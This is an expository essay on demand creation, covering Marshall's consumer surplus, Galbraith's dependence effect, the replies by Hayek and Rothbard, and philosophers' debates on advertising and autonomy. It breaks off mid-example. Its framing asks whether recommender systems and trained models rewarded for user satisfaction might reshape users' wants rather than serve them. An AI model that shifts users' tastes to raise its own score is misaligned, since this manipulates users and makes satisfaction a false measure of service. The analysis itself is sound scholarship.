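# Demand creation in markets and what it implies for systems rewarded for user satisfaction

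## Wants, satisfaction and what sellers are paid for

Demand creation is the practice of selling more by changing what people want, as distinct from supplying what they already want. Suppose a music streaming service asks listeners to rate its playlists out of five, and the average has stuck at 3.5. The service can pay for better recordings and hire skilled people to choose among them, and the average may rise to 4. Or it can spend much less and fill the playlists with background music. Some listeners will leave, but many of those who stay will get used to the music, then grow fond of it, and after a year they may give it a 4 as well. Nobody has lied to them, and their pleasure is real.

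Suppose a business earns more, or a piece of software scores higher, when users are satisfied, and it can also influence what satisfies them. When will it improve the product, and when will it try to change the users instead? Sellers have long been in this position. Recommender systems (software that picks what to show each user) and chatbots are now in it too, and it is an open question how much of what economists worked out about sellers applies to this software.

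### Preferences, demand and surplus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", unlike simply liking X. "Want" is the everyday word for much the same thing, namely what a person would choose or value among the options.

Economists cannot observe preferences directly, so they usually infer them from behaviour. Someone who takes tea when coffee is also available reveals a preference for tea. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016) lists some limits of this method. It assumes that the chooser correctly perceived everything relevant about the choice, and it yields no information about options that were never available. The second limit applies to the streaming case, since a listener who is offered only background music cannot reveal a preference for anything else.

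A demand curve shows how much buyers would purchase at each price. In an example from the OpenStax textbook chapter *Demand, Supply, and Efficiency*, buyers purchase 28 million tablet computers at $80 each and would still purchase 20 million at $90. Many of the people who paid $80 would therefore have paid more. The difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay is a gain to them, which economists call consumer surplus.

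The idea is older than tablets. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, a book that first appeared in 1890, illustrated it with a man who buys tea. At 20 shillings a pound he would buy one pound a year. He would buy a second if the price fell to 14 shillings, a third at 10, and further pounds at 6, 4, 3 and 2. The actual price is 2 shillings, so he buys seven pounds. Their worth to him is at least

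20 + 14 + 10 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 59 shillings.

He pays 7 × 2 = 14 shillings, which leaves a surplus of 45.

That sum depends entirely on how much each pound of tea is worth to him, which is just his preferences expressed in shillings. Those values also reflect his expectations. OpenStax ties willingness to pay to the benefit buyers expect to receive, so the 45 shillings are still counted even if the tea turns out stale.

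### The sovereign consumer

If surplus measures how well a market serves people by their own standards, it is easy to conclude that those standards are what should count. The principle of consumer sovereignty takes consumers' wants as given and holds that production should answer to them. William Harold Hutt, a London-trained economist in Cape Town, popularised the phrase by putting it at the centre of a 1936 book. The idea drew on an older comparison between buying and voting. In 1905, the American economist Frank Fetter had called the market a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote".

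According to Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, Hutt meant consumers' sovereignty as an ideal for judging economic systems, not as a claim that shoppers always know best. Hutt accepted that other people shape our tastes, sometimes on purpose, and had doubts about the social value of persuasive advertising. He even deplored the "appalling taste" of the time. But he thought that economists had no business ranking tastes and that a free society had to tolerate bad ones.

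Frederic Benham, who taught at the London School of Economics, answered worries about advertising by comparing the consumer to a monarch, who may be "advised and cajoled", even by slaves, and remains a monarch. The strength of this argument depends on how far the cajoling goes, because a monarch whose courtiers decide what he will want tomorrow is a monarch only in a limited sense.

### Why economists take tastes as given

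Economists take preferences as given partly because of a division of labour. Jacobs quotes Milton Friedman's view that the formation of wants is "the province of the psychologist", while the economist traces what follows from them. A second reason, which Robert Michael and Gary Becker gave in 1973, is that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. If economists could say "tastes changed" whenever a prediction failed, no evidence could count against their theories. There is also a political reason. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) attributes the assumption partly to a prudent dislike of paternalism, though he argues that it is unrealistic.

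Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everybody, like the Rocky Mountains. On this view, an apparent change in taste should turn out to be a change in prices or incomes, sometimes a subtle one.

Stigler and Becker's best example is music. Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become, but he set such cases aside by assuming that tastes do not change in the meantime. Stigler and Becker wanted to include them. In their model, a person's utility is U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. The listener produces appreciation from time spent listening and a stock of skill, which they call consumption capital. Past listening adds to this stock. As skill grows, appreciation takes less time to produce, so the listener consumes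 more of it even though the function U stays the same.

By this account, the streaming service's customers have the same tastes as before but have become better at enjoying background music. This may well help predict what they do next. The original worry remains, though, because the service still chose which skill they would acquire, and based that choice on cost. Jacobs points out that the charge of arbitrariness also applies to stable tastes, because an economist with a complicated enough utility function can fit fixed preferences to any sequence of choices. Whether tastes "really" changed is then partly a matter of definition.

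### When the market helps to make the wants

Preferences are endogenous to a market when the market helps produce them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith based his critique of affluent societies on the claim that production creates the wants it satisfies, but the idea that markets shape tastes doesn't depend on that critique. Bowles contrasts this idea with a passage in which Hobbes asks the reader to consider men as if they had sprung up from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown. People learn most of their likes and dislikes. Some come from mere exposure, as when repetition forms a habit that becomes a lasting reason for choosing. Others come from work. In experiments by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, under four hours of assigned tasks changed people's attitudes on matters that had no obvious connection with the tasks.

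People can change their behaviour without changing their preferences. A shopper who buys margarine because butter has doubled in price still has the same tastes. Bowles offers a usable test: a changed preference goes on explaining what a person does in situations other than the one that produced it. If the streaming listener switches to a rival service with a superb catalogue and still searches for background music, his or her taste has changed. Bowles concedes that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that where studies exist, other influences look at least as powerful as advertising.

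Endogenous preferences create two problems for economists, and Marshall's tea example shows both. Suppose a merchant's campaign makes the man willing to pay twice as much for every pound. The old list of what he would pay predicts that he will cut back to five pounds if the price rises to 4 shillings, but he would now keep buying seven. A new survey could correct that prediction. The problem of evaluation is worse. At the old price of 2 shillings, his seven pounds are now worth 118 shillings to him and his surplus has risen from 45 to 104, though the tea hasn't changed. The new list implies that he is 59 shillings better off, the old list implies that he isn't, and the definition of consumer surplus doesn't determine which list to use.

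Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that consumers with fixed preferences and perfect information about prices and qualities have no reason to respond to advertising. The merchant's campaign would be pointless under these textbook assumptions. General Motors nevertheless spent $2.14 billion on advertising in 2001. Presumably the company was getting something for the money, so at least one of the assumptions must be false, and it matters a great deal which one.

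### Four things a seller can do to a buyer

The simplest way for a seller to earn money is to meet an existing want. People on a street like fresh bread and walk a mile to get it, and then someone opens a bakery on the corner. The residents' tastes haven't changed, but they no longer have to walk as far for bread.

A seller can also tell buyers how to meet a want they already have. Bowles observes that people take aspirin because they dislike pain and believe the pill relieves it. A pharmacist who mentions that the cheap packet contains the same drug as the expensive one increases sales of the cheap packet by changing what customers believe, without changing their dislike of pain.

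Creating a new want is different. A child who has never heard of a series of collectable cards does not miss them. Then a magazine comes with a free pack that is two cards short of a set, and soon the child wants the missing two, which only the manufacturer can supply. A follower of Stigler and Becker could redescribe this as an old want for status in the playground, and might be right. But the want for the cards themselves is new, and the manufacturer earns its money by selling cards.

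The last possibility, moving an existing want towards something cheaper to supply, gets less attention, and it is the one in the streaming case. For example, a café's regulars come for good coffee, but good beans are expensive. The café starts to push large, milky, syrupy drinks in which nobody could tell good beans from bad, and after some months the regulars prefer them and find plain espresso harsh. They still want a nice coffee. The café may sell no more cups than before, at the same price, to customers who are just as happy. Its gain comes entirely from lower costs, so an observer who looked only at demand could miss it.

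One act can do several of these things at once. Bagwell recounts that Edward Chamberlin, who brought advertising into economic theory in 1933, held that advertising both informs buyers and changes what they want. Either effect lets the firm sell more at a given price, so a rise in sales is poor evidence of how the seller influenced the buyer.

### Purchases, engagement and measured satisfaction

What a seller does depends on what earns it money, or more generally on its reward signal, the quantity used as its score. Three reward signals matter most. Purchases are the classic one. Engagement is observed use, such as clicks, time spent and return visits, and it matters to any business that sells its users' attention to advertisers. Measured satisfaction is how pleased users say or signal they are, through star ratings, surveys or a thumbs-up button.

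Purchases, engagement and satisfaction often go together, so people confuse them without noticing, but they can also diverge. Someone who buys a gym membership in January and never uses it has made a purchase without engaging. A person with a blocked sink who finds the right instructions in twenty seconds is delighted, but has bought nothing and barely engaged. Someone who plays a phone game until two in the morning has engaged a great deal and may feel bad about it the next day. In 1997, Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues drew a related distinction between the utility that governs a decision and the utility a person later experiences.

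Measured satisfaction is an imperfect signal of welfare, like the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates several views of what welfare is, and the problems with each view carry over to the signals. If welfare is getting what one wishes for, then choices are decent evidence of it, except that people can wish for things out of ignorance or to their own harm. If welfare is a state of mind such as happiness or satisfaction, ratings look better, but the standard objection is that people can be content despite deprivation. That objection fits the streaming listeners fairly well. An average rating can also rise because the least satisfied users have left and no longer rate anything.

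An optimizer is any process that keeps what raises its score. A firm is an optimizer insofar as it drops product lines that lose money and repeats those that sell. The term also covers A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of visitors and keeps the version that scores better. It also covers trained models, which are programs whose internal numbers a training procedure repeatedly adjusts to produce higher-scoring outputs.

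A seller can change customers' tastes without intending to, or even thinking about them. Suppose the café belongs to a chain that tries different menus in different towns and keeps the ones customers rate highest after six months. The sweet, milky menus stay because they score well, and they score well partly because six months of them changed what the customers like.

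## The dependence effect: Galbraith's argument and Hayek's reply

In 1958 the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that, across whole economies, businesses had come to satisfy wants that people had largely because businesses were producing the goods. His book *The Affluent Society* attacked rich countries for attaching so much importance to producing ever more consumer goods while, in his view, their public services were squalid. Much of the attack depends on one short chapter, *The Dependence Effect* (1958).

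### Production and the wants it satisfies

The original version of Galbraith's chapter, also available as *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect* (1958), starts with two beliefs that he attributes to his fellow economists. The first is that wants do not become much less urgent as people satisfy more of them, or at least that nobody can show that they do. The second is that wants come from the consumer's own personality, so economists can take them as given. Galbraith thought the first belief offended common sense, but he admitted that he couldn't disprove it. A man who was once hungry may now be well fed and sick with envy of his neighbour's new car, and nobody can prove that the hunger was worse. Galbraith therefore challenged the second belief.

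His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People defend higher production by pointing to the urgency of the wants it satisfies.
2. Wants are urgent in the required sense only if they are original with the person who has them. Above all, the process that satisfies them must not also have created them.
3. In an affluent society, production creates many of the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when one household's purchases make the neighbours want the same things, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
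4. Satisfying those wants is therefore no defence of the production.

Galbraith gave the name "dependence effect" to this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them. For the passive route, which he called emulation, he relied on John Maynard Keynes, who had written that people's needs to keep up with or outdo others may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. For the active route, he cited American advertising spending, which he reported was about ten billion dollars in 1956 and had been growing by more than a billion a year. He allowed that not all of this spending went into creating wants, but thought the sum was too big for a theory of demand to ignore.

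Galbraith illustrates the argument with two images. In the first, demons attack a man every morning with a craving, one day for silk shirts and another day for chamber pots. If the demons simply turn up, it makes sense for him to go out and find the goods. But if he bred the demons himself, and everything he does to quiet them stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. In the second, someone who praises production for satisfying the wants it creates is like an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning.

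Galbraith's conclusion about welfare is more cautious than his imagery. He wrote that economists could no longer assume welfare to be greater at a higher level of production than at a lower one, and added, "It may be the same." He did not claim that higher output makes people worse off.

Suppose a household wants ten things and owns seven of them. A few years later it owns nine, but advertising and the neighbours have raised the number it wants to twelve, so it still has three unmet wants. If welfare depends on the number of unmet wants, the household is no better off. It would have gained if it had come to want only eleven things, and lost if it had come to want fifteen. It is hard to say whether unmet wants are the right thing to count, since a person with nine satisfied wants may well have a fuller life than a person with seven.

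Economists had complained about salesmanship before Galbraith. In 1923 Thorstein Veblen described steady spending on salesmanship as a "quantity production of consumers". Steedman, in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, quotes Frank Knight's 1934 complaint that markets too often turn out "wants for goods rather than goods for the satisfaction of wants". A critic in The New York Review of Books (1972) claimed that forty-one pages by Veblen contained everything Galbraith had to say about advertising. Galbraith's chapter provoked economists because he inferred the value of satisfying a want from the want's source.

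### Hayek's reply

The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek attacked that inference in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He accepted much of what Galbraith wrote about the origin of wants, but argued that Galbraith's conclusions didn't follow from it.

Hayek wrote that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex. People learn to want everything else because they live among others who provide it and enjoy it. He argued that calling a desire unimportant because it isn't innate amounts to saying that "the whole cultural achievement of man is not important".

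Hayek's example was literature. Nobody felt a need for novels before novels existed, so producing them created the want. His own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow was not original with him, but he did not think this made it less important than other needs. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. If Galbraith's reasoning were sound, a pupil's love of poetry would be worth nothing because a teacher had produced it.

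Hayek also thought the passage from Keynes gave a misleading picture of what people buy. Keynes had distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs whose satisfaction lifts them above their neighbours. Hayek thought most goods that civilised life depends on meet neither kind of need. People know about these goods only through their culture, but they want them for the feelings the goods give them and would still enjoy them if nobody was looking.

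Hayek then turned to Galbraith's claim that wants are "dependent on" production, or its "fruits". He thought these phrases suggested, without quite asserting, that producers determine what consumers want, and he professed not to know whether Galbraith was confused or merely skilful. Hayek argued that every producer tries to shape consumers' wants, but how far each succeeds also depends on what the others do and on many other influences. Together, their uncoordinated efforts are one element of the environment in which people form their tastes, and each consumer can still choose among the competing offers.

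Hayek conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He immediately dismissed this possibility, saying that it was not true and that nobody had made it credible. The concession means that his disagreement with Galbraith is partly about facts, but he gave no evidence about how much influence producers have.

Hayek also made an argument about policy. He recalled that some people in Europe used to go short of food in order to dress respectably. They may have been foolish, but they did not have more income than they could use wisely. Likewise, people whom advertisers persuade to spend badly may still have important unmet needs. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a family can afford higher taxes just because one of its wants is contrived. A family that gives up its chrome tailfins might have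 a better use for the money than the government has, though this does not justify buying the tailfins.

### Learned wants and supplier-controlled wants

Galbraith's second premise contains two requirements, and Hayek's example of literature bears on them differently. The first is that an urgent want must be "original" with the person. If Galbraith meant that literally, Hayek refuted him, because hardly anything people care about would qualify. But Galbraith also wrote that a society can have an admirable case for satisfying wants even if their origins are bizarre or immoral. The second requirement is that the process of satisfying wants must not create them. If it does, he said, the case fails. The encyclopedia entry at Econlib quotes this passage to distinguish Galbraith's argument from Veblen's attack on conspicuous consumption, the buying of things for show.

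Some of Hayek's admirers still consider only Galbraith's requirement that wants originate with the person who has them. In *Hayek for the 21st Century*, DiLorenzo (2025) says Galbraith held that everything beyond the needs people think of by themselves is useless and wasteful, and calls Hayek's essay a complete demolition. Galbraith's phrase "original with himself" invites that reading. His example of the demons, however, describes a loop in which a man helps create the cravings he then tries to satisfy. The cravings are equally odd whether the demons came uninvited or the man bred them, but Galbraith doubts that more goods are the answer only if the man bred them.

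Another of Galbraith's images shows that urgency was the wrong word for what troubled him. He describes a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The pedestrians' need for a bed is urgent, and it counts even though the doctor caused it. But nobody should praise the doctor for meeting that need, or use the number of filled beds to measure how well he serves the town. An injured man is better off in a bed than in the road, but the doctor's record should be judged against the man's condition before the doctor hit him.

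Galbraith had a separate reason to think that created wants lack urgency. A hungry man, he wrote, never needs to be told that he needs food, so if advertising can work on a want, the want cannot be very pressing. But advertising can succeed because people know too little, as well as because they have nearly everything. Many people had to be told about smoke alarms, even though they urgently needed protection from fire.

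Hayek's literature example partly answers the argument about the loop, because writing also produces readers who then want more writing. If every such loop deprived satisfaction of its value, the satisfaction novels give would have no value, so Galbraith's general rule is false even in its better version. An important difference from the doctor and his car is that Austen did not choose what her readers would be like and then collect the payment for pleasing them. A teacher who gives a pupil a taste for novels usually gains nothing when the pupil buys one, and the pupil can satisfy that taste at any bookshop or library.

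Suppose instead that one publisher runs all of a country's schools, chooses their reading list and is the only bookseller. Stories assembled from a few stock plots cost it very little to produce, so its schools teach children to love them. The children come to love these stories and happily buy them as adults. Their satisfaction is as real as Hayek's with Trollope, but it is poor evidence that the publisher has served them well, because the publisher could have obtained the same satisfaction with almost any book it chose to teach.

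A learned want is one that a person would not have without the example or teaching of others, or without past experience. A want is supplier-controlled when the party that gains from satisfying it can also decide whether people have it, or what form it takes. Nearly all wants are learned, and being learned has little bearing on a want's worth. Supplier control is a narrower condition that comes in degrees, and it weakens the inference that a supplier served its customers well because they are satisfied. Hayek's concession concerns supplier control, although he stated it as if control were all or nothing. A seller that cannot determine what anybody wants may still be able to nudge a tenth of its customers towards something cheaper to make, and the satisfaction of those customers would be weaker evidence that it had served them well.

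Hayek argued that even if each consumer were exposed to pressure from only one producer, the far more powerful example of other consumers would soon offset any harm. That seems right when different producers have influenced different people. But if one producer has persuaded most of a town, the example of those residents pushes the rest the same way. Hayek had just made a similar point himself, writing that once producers have swayed some consumers, it is the example of those consumers that influences the rest.

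The first premise of Galbraith's argument also needs qualifying. People defend production for reasons other than the wants it satisfies, above all for the jobs and incomes it provides. Galbraith recognized this and, according to his critic Murray Rothbard, proposed making income less dependent on production through unemployment benefits that would rise almost to the level of ordinary wages in a depression. So the dependence effect, even if it is real and large, undermines only one of the arguments for producing more.

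### Would a seller bother to create a want?

Rothbard, an American economist who shared Hayek's enthusiasm for markets, wrote the angriest reply, a section of his treatise *Man, Economy, and State* titled *Professor Galbraith and the Sin of Affluence*. He argued that advertising cannot create wants, since each person must adopt for himself the ideas on which he acts. He also asked how Galbraith had managed to resist advertisements and write a book against them if they determined what people want.

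Hayek's reply is a fair point against the view that producers control what consumers want. But a campaign may be very profitable even if it moves only one viewer in fifty. People can also adopt an idea for themselves after someone else has worked hard to put it in their minds.

Rothbard argued that creating a want costs a company more than meeting one that already exists. Suppose consumers already want a cleanser that needs no rubbing. A company can make one and tell people about it, or it can make a blue cleanser and spend a fortune convincing the public that cleansers ought to be blue. A sensible business would choose the first. If companies could simply manufacture wants, Rothbard added, they would hardly spend large and growing sums on finding out what consumers want, and they would never go bankrupt. He quoted his teacher Ludwig von Mises, who remarked that no amount of advertising would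 have let the candlemakers hold out against the electric bulb.

The candles do show that persuasion has limits against a much better product. The comparison of costs, however, depends on the want. Rothbard considered a seller that invents a want from nothing, which is probably the most expensive case. The café's owners save money on beans every day once their regulars prefer syrup, so they can afford to spend a fairly large amount on changing those regulars' tastes. When good products are expensive and tastes are easy to change, the same cost comparison that keeps companies away from blue cleansers favours changing the customer's tastes.

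Market research is also consistent with both accounts, because a company has to know what people want whether it means to serve those wants or redirect them. The philosopher Robert Arrington, who mostly defends advertising, describes how agencies in the mid-twentieth century used "motivational research" to identify hidden needs, such as security or power, and then designed advertisements that tied products to them. One idea was to sell air conditioners to people who felt unsafe at night, because the hum would drown out small noises.

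Rothbard also held that buyers test every advertisement when they use the product. If the no-rub cleanser needs rubbing, it will soon disappear from the shops. This test guards against false claims about products but does little to guard against changed tastes, because a customer who has learned to like blue cleanser will get what the advertisement promised.

Rothbard's stronger objection was that Galbraith applied a double standard. Governments also employ press agents and publicists, some of whom campaign for larger budgets for their own agencies. Galbraith himself wanted more public spending on education that would, among other things, raise people's demand for art and literature. If a supplier's influence over wants makes private demand a doubtful guide, the same is true of demand for public services. Rothbard thought the problem was worse for public services, since taxpayers must pay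 for the persuasion and have no product to test.

The same section contains an argument that more goods must be worth having, because people keep working for their last $1,000 of income and would gladly accept another $1,000. Galbraith could agree that people want the extra income. On his account, they work for the extra goods because production keeps giving them new things to want, so their willingness to work doesn't show that the goods are worth having.

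### When the neighbours create the want

Suppliers don't control the passive half of the dependence effect, which is emulation. A neighbour's car can make the rest of the street feel that their own cars are shabby without anyone planning it. Hayek thought that people exaggerated this motive and that it wasn't really relevant to Galbraith's main thesis. He was wrong about its relevance, because Galbraith named emulation as one of the two ways production creates wants.

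In a footnote, Rothbard asked where the Joneses got the idea of wanting a thing if everyone wants it only because the Joneses have it. Somebody must have wanted it for its own sake. That is true, but it does little to help the neighbours. Jones may have bought the first car on the street because he had a long drive to work, and his neighbours may then have spent years trying to outdo one another.

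Dutt (2008), in *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*, rebuilds Galbraith's argument around relative consumption, meaning what a person consumes compared with what others do. Suppose the satisfaction people get from a car depends entirely on how it compares with the other cars in the street. If every household trades up from a $20,000 car to a $30,000 one, the comparisons stay the same, so nobody is more satisfied and each household is $10,000 poorer. If people also enjoy a better car for itself, they keep some of the gain. How far Galbraith's conclusion holds therefore depends on how much of the satisfaction comes from comparison, which researchers can try to measure.

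Dutt considers the objection that firms cannot create wants without consumers' consent, because firms don't control consumers. In the example of the street of cars, every household consents to trading up and has a good reason to, since it would fall behind if it kept its old car. The waste arises because each purchase makes the neighbours' cars worth less to them, and the buyer doesn't bear that loss.

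Dutt also modelled the economy-wide effects of advertising that raises workers' consumption. At first incomes rise, because both workers and capitalists are spending more. Workers then borrow to keep up with the richer capitalists. In time they owe more than they own, and interest payments move income from them to lenders, who save a larger share of it, so total spending falls. In this model the extra wants end up reducing workers' net income and do not make them happier.

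Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, argues that supporters of redistribution can use Galbraith's theory to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. The economist A. C. Pigou had argued for redistributing wealth from the rich to the poor because the poor would get more satisfaction from it. His opponents objected that nobody can prove such a comparison. Roughly, Douglas's argument is that if a rich man wants a second yacht only because production made him want it, then losing both the want and the yacht leaves him no worse off, and any benefit to a poor family is a clear gain. But a tax would take away the yacht without removing the want. Unless the want fades when there is less production to sustain it, the rich man is worse off, and supporters must again compare his loss with the poor family's gain.

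### What makes a want one's own

Hayek showed that a want can belong to a person without being innate, but he did not explain what makes it that person's own. Galbraith's word "original" does not explain this either. Philosophers of business ethics treated the problem as one about autonomy, or control over one's own desires and choices.

In *Advertising and Behavior Control*, Arrington (1982) argued that advertising does not inherently violate consumers' autonomy and does not often do so in practice. Starting from Hayek's point, he wrote that his desires for a certain Burgundy and for the music of Satie came from his culture but were truly his from the moment they struck him. To identify desires that are not a person's own, he borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that people have desires about their desires. A kleptomaniac wants to steal but also wants to be rid of that desire,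 so it is in a sense foreign to him. A desire that a person is content to have is his own, wherever it came from. By this test, Arrington disowned his craving for a steak sauce whose name a repetitive commercial had drilled into his head. But he thought that people accept most of the desires they pick up from advertising, citing as evidence that they repeatedly buy the same products without regret.

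Arrington also argued that one person controls another only if the controller intends a certain act, brings it about, and intends to supply every missing condition for it. Advertisers rarely do all three. They take a desire people already have, such as a desire for youth or adventure, and attach a product to it.

Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, replied that advertising does override autonomy when it manipulates people without their knowledge and for no good reason. He had in mind subliminal messages, endless repetition and images that link a product to unconscious desires for sex or power. A shopper who sees an advertisement for a clothes sale and buys a jacket because he likes its colour is still deciding for himself. Crisp contrasted him with the audience of a New Jersey cinema that was said to have flashed messages about ice cream too briefly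 for anyone to notice, and to have sold a great deal of it. The contrast works as a thought experiment even if the story is untrue.

Crisp argued that most people strongly want others not to manipulate them in secret. A desire for ice cream produced by such manipulation conflicts with that wish, even if they are otherwise happy to want ice cream. Repeat purchases don't show that customers weren't manipulated, because customers would also return if the manipulation had worked extremely well. This matters beyond the ethics of advertising, because sellers often cite returning customers as proof that they give people what they want, even where they can shape those wants.

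Crisp also gave a counterexample to Arrington's account of control. An evil genius puts electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig. The electrodes work by linking the dance to the man's existing desire for power, so the genius has not supplied every condition. By Arrington's definition, the genius isn't in control, which is absurd. Crisp proposed instead that control occurs when someone causes another person to act for reasons that person could not accept as good.

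Both philosophers rely on what people would say about their own desires, but advertising might influence that too. Aylsworth (2020), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, describes Richard Lippke's argument that advertising sells a whole way of life along with the products. People who have absorbed that way of life will approve of wanting the products, so their approval is weak evidence that the desire is autonomous. Andrew Sneddon similarly argued that consumer culture makes it harder for people to imagine other ways to live. Anne Cunningham objected that, by Sneddon's standard, only the few people who constantly question the meaning of life would count as autonomous. Aylsworth thinks this objection is somewhat unfair, because Sneddon may require only the ability to question one's life, and because autonomy comes in degrees.

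Aylsworth's own proposal is to look at how a desire developed. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted it after thinking about it in a minimally rational and uninhibited way. An advantage of this test is that it permits some manipulation. For example, a man who wants to drink less might be glad of advertisements that quietly put him off beer. But if the streaming listeners had been told at the start that the service would play them background music until they grew fond of it, because background music was cheap, many would have objected, and their later fondness doesn't cancel that objection. Others might not have minded, and the test would count their new taste as their own.

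Whether people choose autonomously is a separate question from whether their choices make them better off. A secretly planted taste for vegetables might do a person good, and people can freely enter a contest over cars that leaves everyone poorer. So the philosophers' debate about autonomy does not settle whether higher output raises welfare. But a note at the end of Arrington's paper is directly relevant to Galbraith and Hayek. Arrington was defending advertisers against the charge that they mould tastes as well as appeal to them. He wrote that if "tastes" means basic desires, then advertisers who intentionally mould them do control their customers to that extent, though he doubted there was evidence that this happens. Hayek made an exception for much the same case in his defence of markets.

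Whether that case is common is an empirical question. Economists can try to measure how strongly sellers shape wants, as opposed to informing buyers or winning them from a rival, and test whether competition keeps that power small, as Hayek and Rothbard expected. Rival sellers may cancel out one another's influence when they pull customers in different directions, but it is less clear what would stop them if they would all gain from the same change in taste.

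## How to judge a sale when the seller has changed the buyer's tastes

Even if economists could measure exactly how far a campaign changed people's tastes, they would still face the problem of Marshall's tea drinker, who gained when judged by his new values but not by his old ones. Anyone judging whether markets supply too much advertising has to deal with this problem. Economists have done so in very different ways, mostly because they disagree about why people respond to advertising.

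### Three views of why advertising works

Bagwell sorts economists' answers into three groups. The persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, is that advertising changes tastes. In 1928 the economist Dorothea Braithwaite argued that demand before a campaign reflects what buyers truly want, so the campaign leads them to buy the wrong amounts, at prices that include the cost of persuading them. She showed that, by this standard, a monopolist's advertising can make consumers better off only if the price falls. The price might fall because larger sales can make each unit cheaper to produce, but persuasion can also make buyers loyal to a brand and so willing to accept higher prices. *Advertising and Market Structure* (Schmalensee, 1982) mentions liquid bleach, which critics of advertising often cite because the heavily advertised brands cost much more than physically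 identical ones.

The informative view took hold in the 1960s, mainly among Chicago School economists. Shoppers often don't know what is for sale, where, or at what price, and finding out takes time. Advertising saves them some of that time and makes it harder for shops to overcharge. Supporters cite spectacles, which cost more in American states that banned advertising for them. On this view, there is no problem of choosing which tastes to judge a sale by, because advertising leaves buyers' tastes unchanged and helps them choose better by telling them more.

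Many advertisements contain hardly any facts, but Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that even these inform buyers indirectly. A firm with a good product wins repeat customers, so it gains more from each person who tries the product than a firm with a bad one does, and it can afford to advertise more. Heavy advertising is then a sign of quality, whatever the advertisement shows. Schmalensee replied that a bad product is usually cheaper to make, so its maker may earn more on each first sale, and in extreme cases the worst brands advertise the most.

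Even purely informative advertising can be excessive. In a 1977 model by Gerard Butters, firms send advertisements to people at random. An advertisement that announces the highest price anyone will pay makes a sale only if it reaches somebody who has received no other. That is also the only case in which one more advertisement creates an additional sale. The firm's gain therefore equals society's, and firms send the right number of advertisements. But when Butters allowed people who had received no advertisements to search for sellers, firms sent too many.

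The complementary view also comes from Chicago. Its supporters think people consume advertising along with the product and value the product more because of it. In their view, advertising doesn't change tastes and needn't inform anybody.

### Fixed tastes, with advertising as something people consume

Stigler and Becker explained the response to advertising in much the same way as the growing love of music, without any change in tastes. What people want, in their model, is a basic "commodity" such as prestige, which they produce for themselves from things they buy. Someone who buys x pairs of shoes from a firm that advertises at level A obtains

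Z = g(A) × x

units of prestige, where g rises with A. If a pair costs p, each unit of prestige costs p/g(A). Say that a $100 pair gives its owner 10 units before a campaign and 20 units after it. The price of prestige has fallen from $10 to $5, so he may well buy more shoes, though he cares about prestige exactly as much as he always did.

Stigler and Becker allowed that buyers may believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that they are getting more. If the belief is false, the price of prestige has fallen only in the buyer's imagination. The model can still predict the purchase, but it gives no reason to think that the buyer gained. Prestige is an awkward case because a false claim about it can come true. Steedman's example is a campaign that suggests a product is in fashion when it isn't. If enough people believe it, the product becomes fashionable.

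Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat advertisements as one of the things people consume. A person's utility is U(A, X, Y), where A is advertising, X is the advertised product and Y is everything else. This function represents the person's tastes, and it never changes. The theory mainly requires that more advertising raise the value of an additional unit of the product, as a film makes people want popcorn. The advertisement may be a "good", which people would pay to see, or a "bad", which they will watch only if somebody compensates them. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, a summary of the theory, includes a fair challenge to the view that advertising changes tastes. Prestigious restaurants and expensive cars put social pressure on people just as advertisements do, but economists don't usually say that these products change tastes.

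Becker and Murphy argued that television and radio advertisements tend to lower audiences' utility, and that the programmes compensate people for watching or listening to them. An advertisement can make people feel worse and still sell the product, just as bereavement and divorce make people drink more. Suppose a teenager would rate his life at 8 without a certain pair of shoes and at 10 with them. Then he sees an advertisement in which everybody popular is wearing them, and his ratings fall to 3 without the shoes and 9 with them. The shoes now add 6 points instead of 2, so he will pay much more for them, yet he is worse off than before whether he buys them or not.

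Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, argues that Becker and Murphy's theory mostly supports Galbraith, although people often cite it against him. Quiggin compares advertising to free salted nuts, which increase beer sales. Advertisements that make people discontented with what they own sell products just as effectively as pleasant ones, but hardly anyone would watch them without the programmes. Billboards are worse, because passers-by get nothing in return for seeing them.

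Television viewers might still gain from the bargain overall if the programmes are good enough. According to Bagwell, Becker and Murphy argued that a monopolist may supply too little of an advertisement that people dislike, if they accept it voluntarily and the product's price doesn't rise. But a viewer can judge that bargain only if he knows what the advertisements will do to him. As Quiggin points out, the model assumes that consumers know their own tastes and how those tastes may change, but a ten-year-old watching cartoons probably doesn't know this.

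### One campaign scored three ways

Suppose a firm is the only seller of a certain hot sauce. Weekly demand is

p = 10 − 0.04q,

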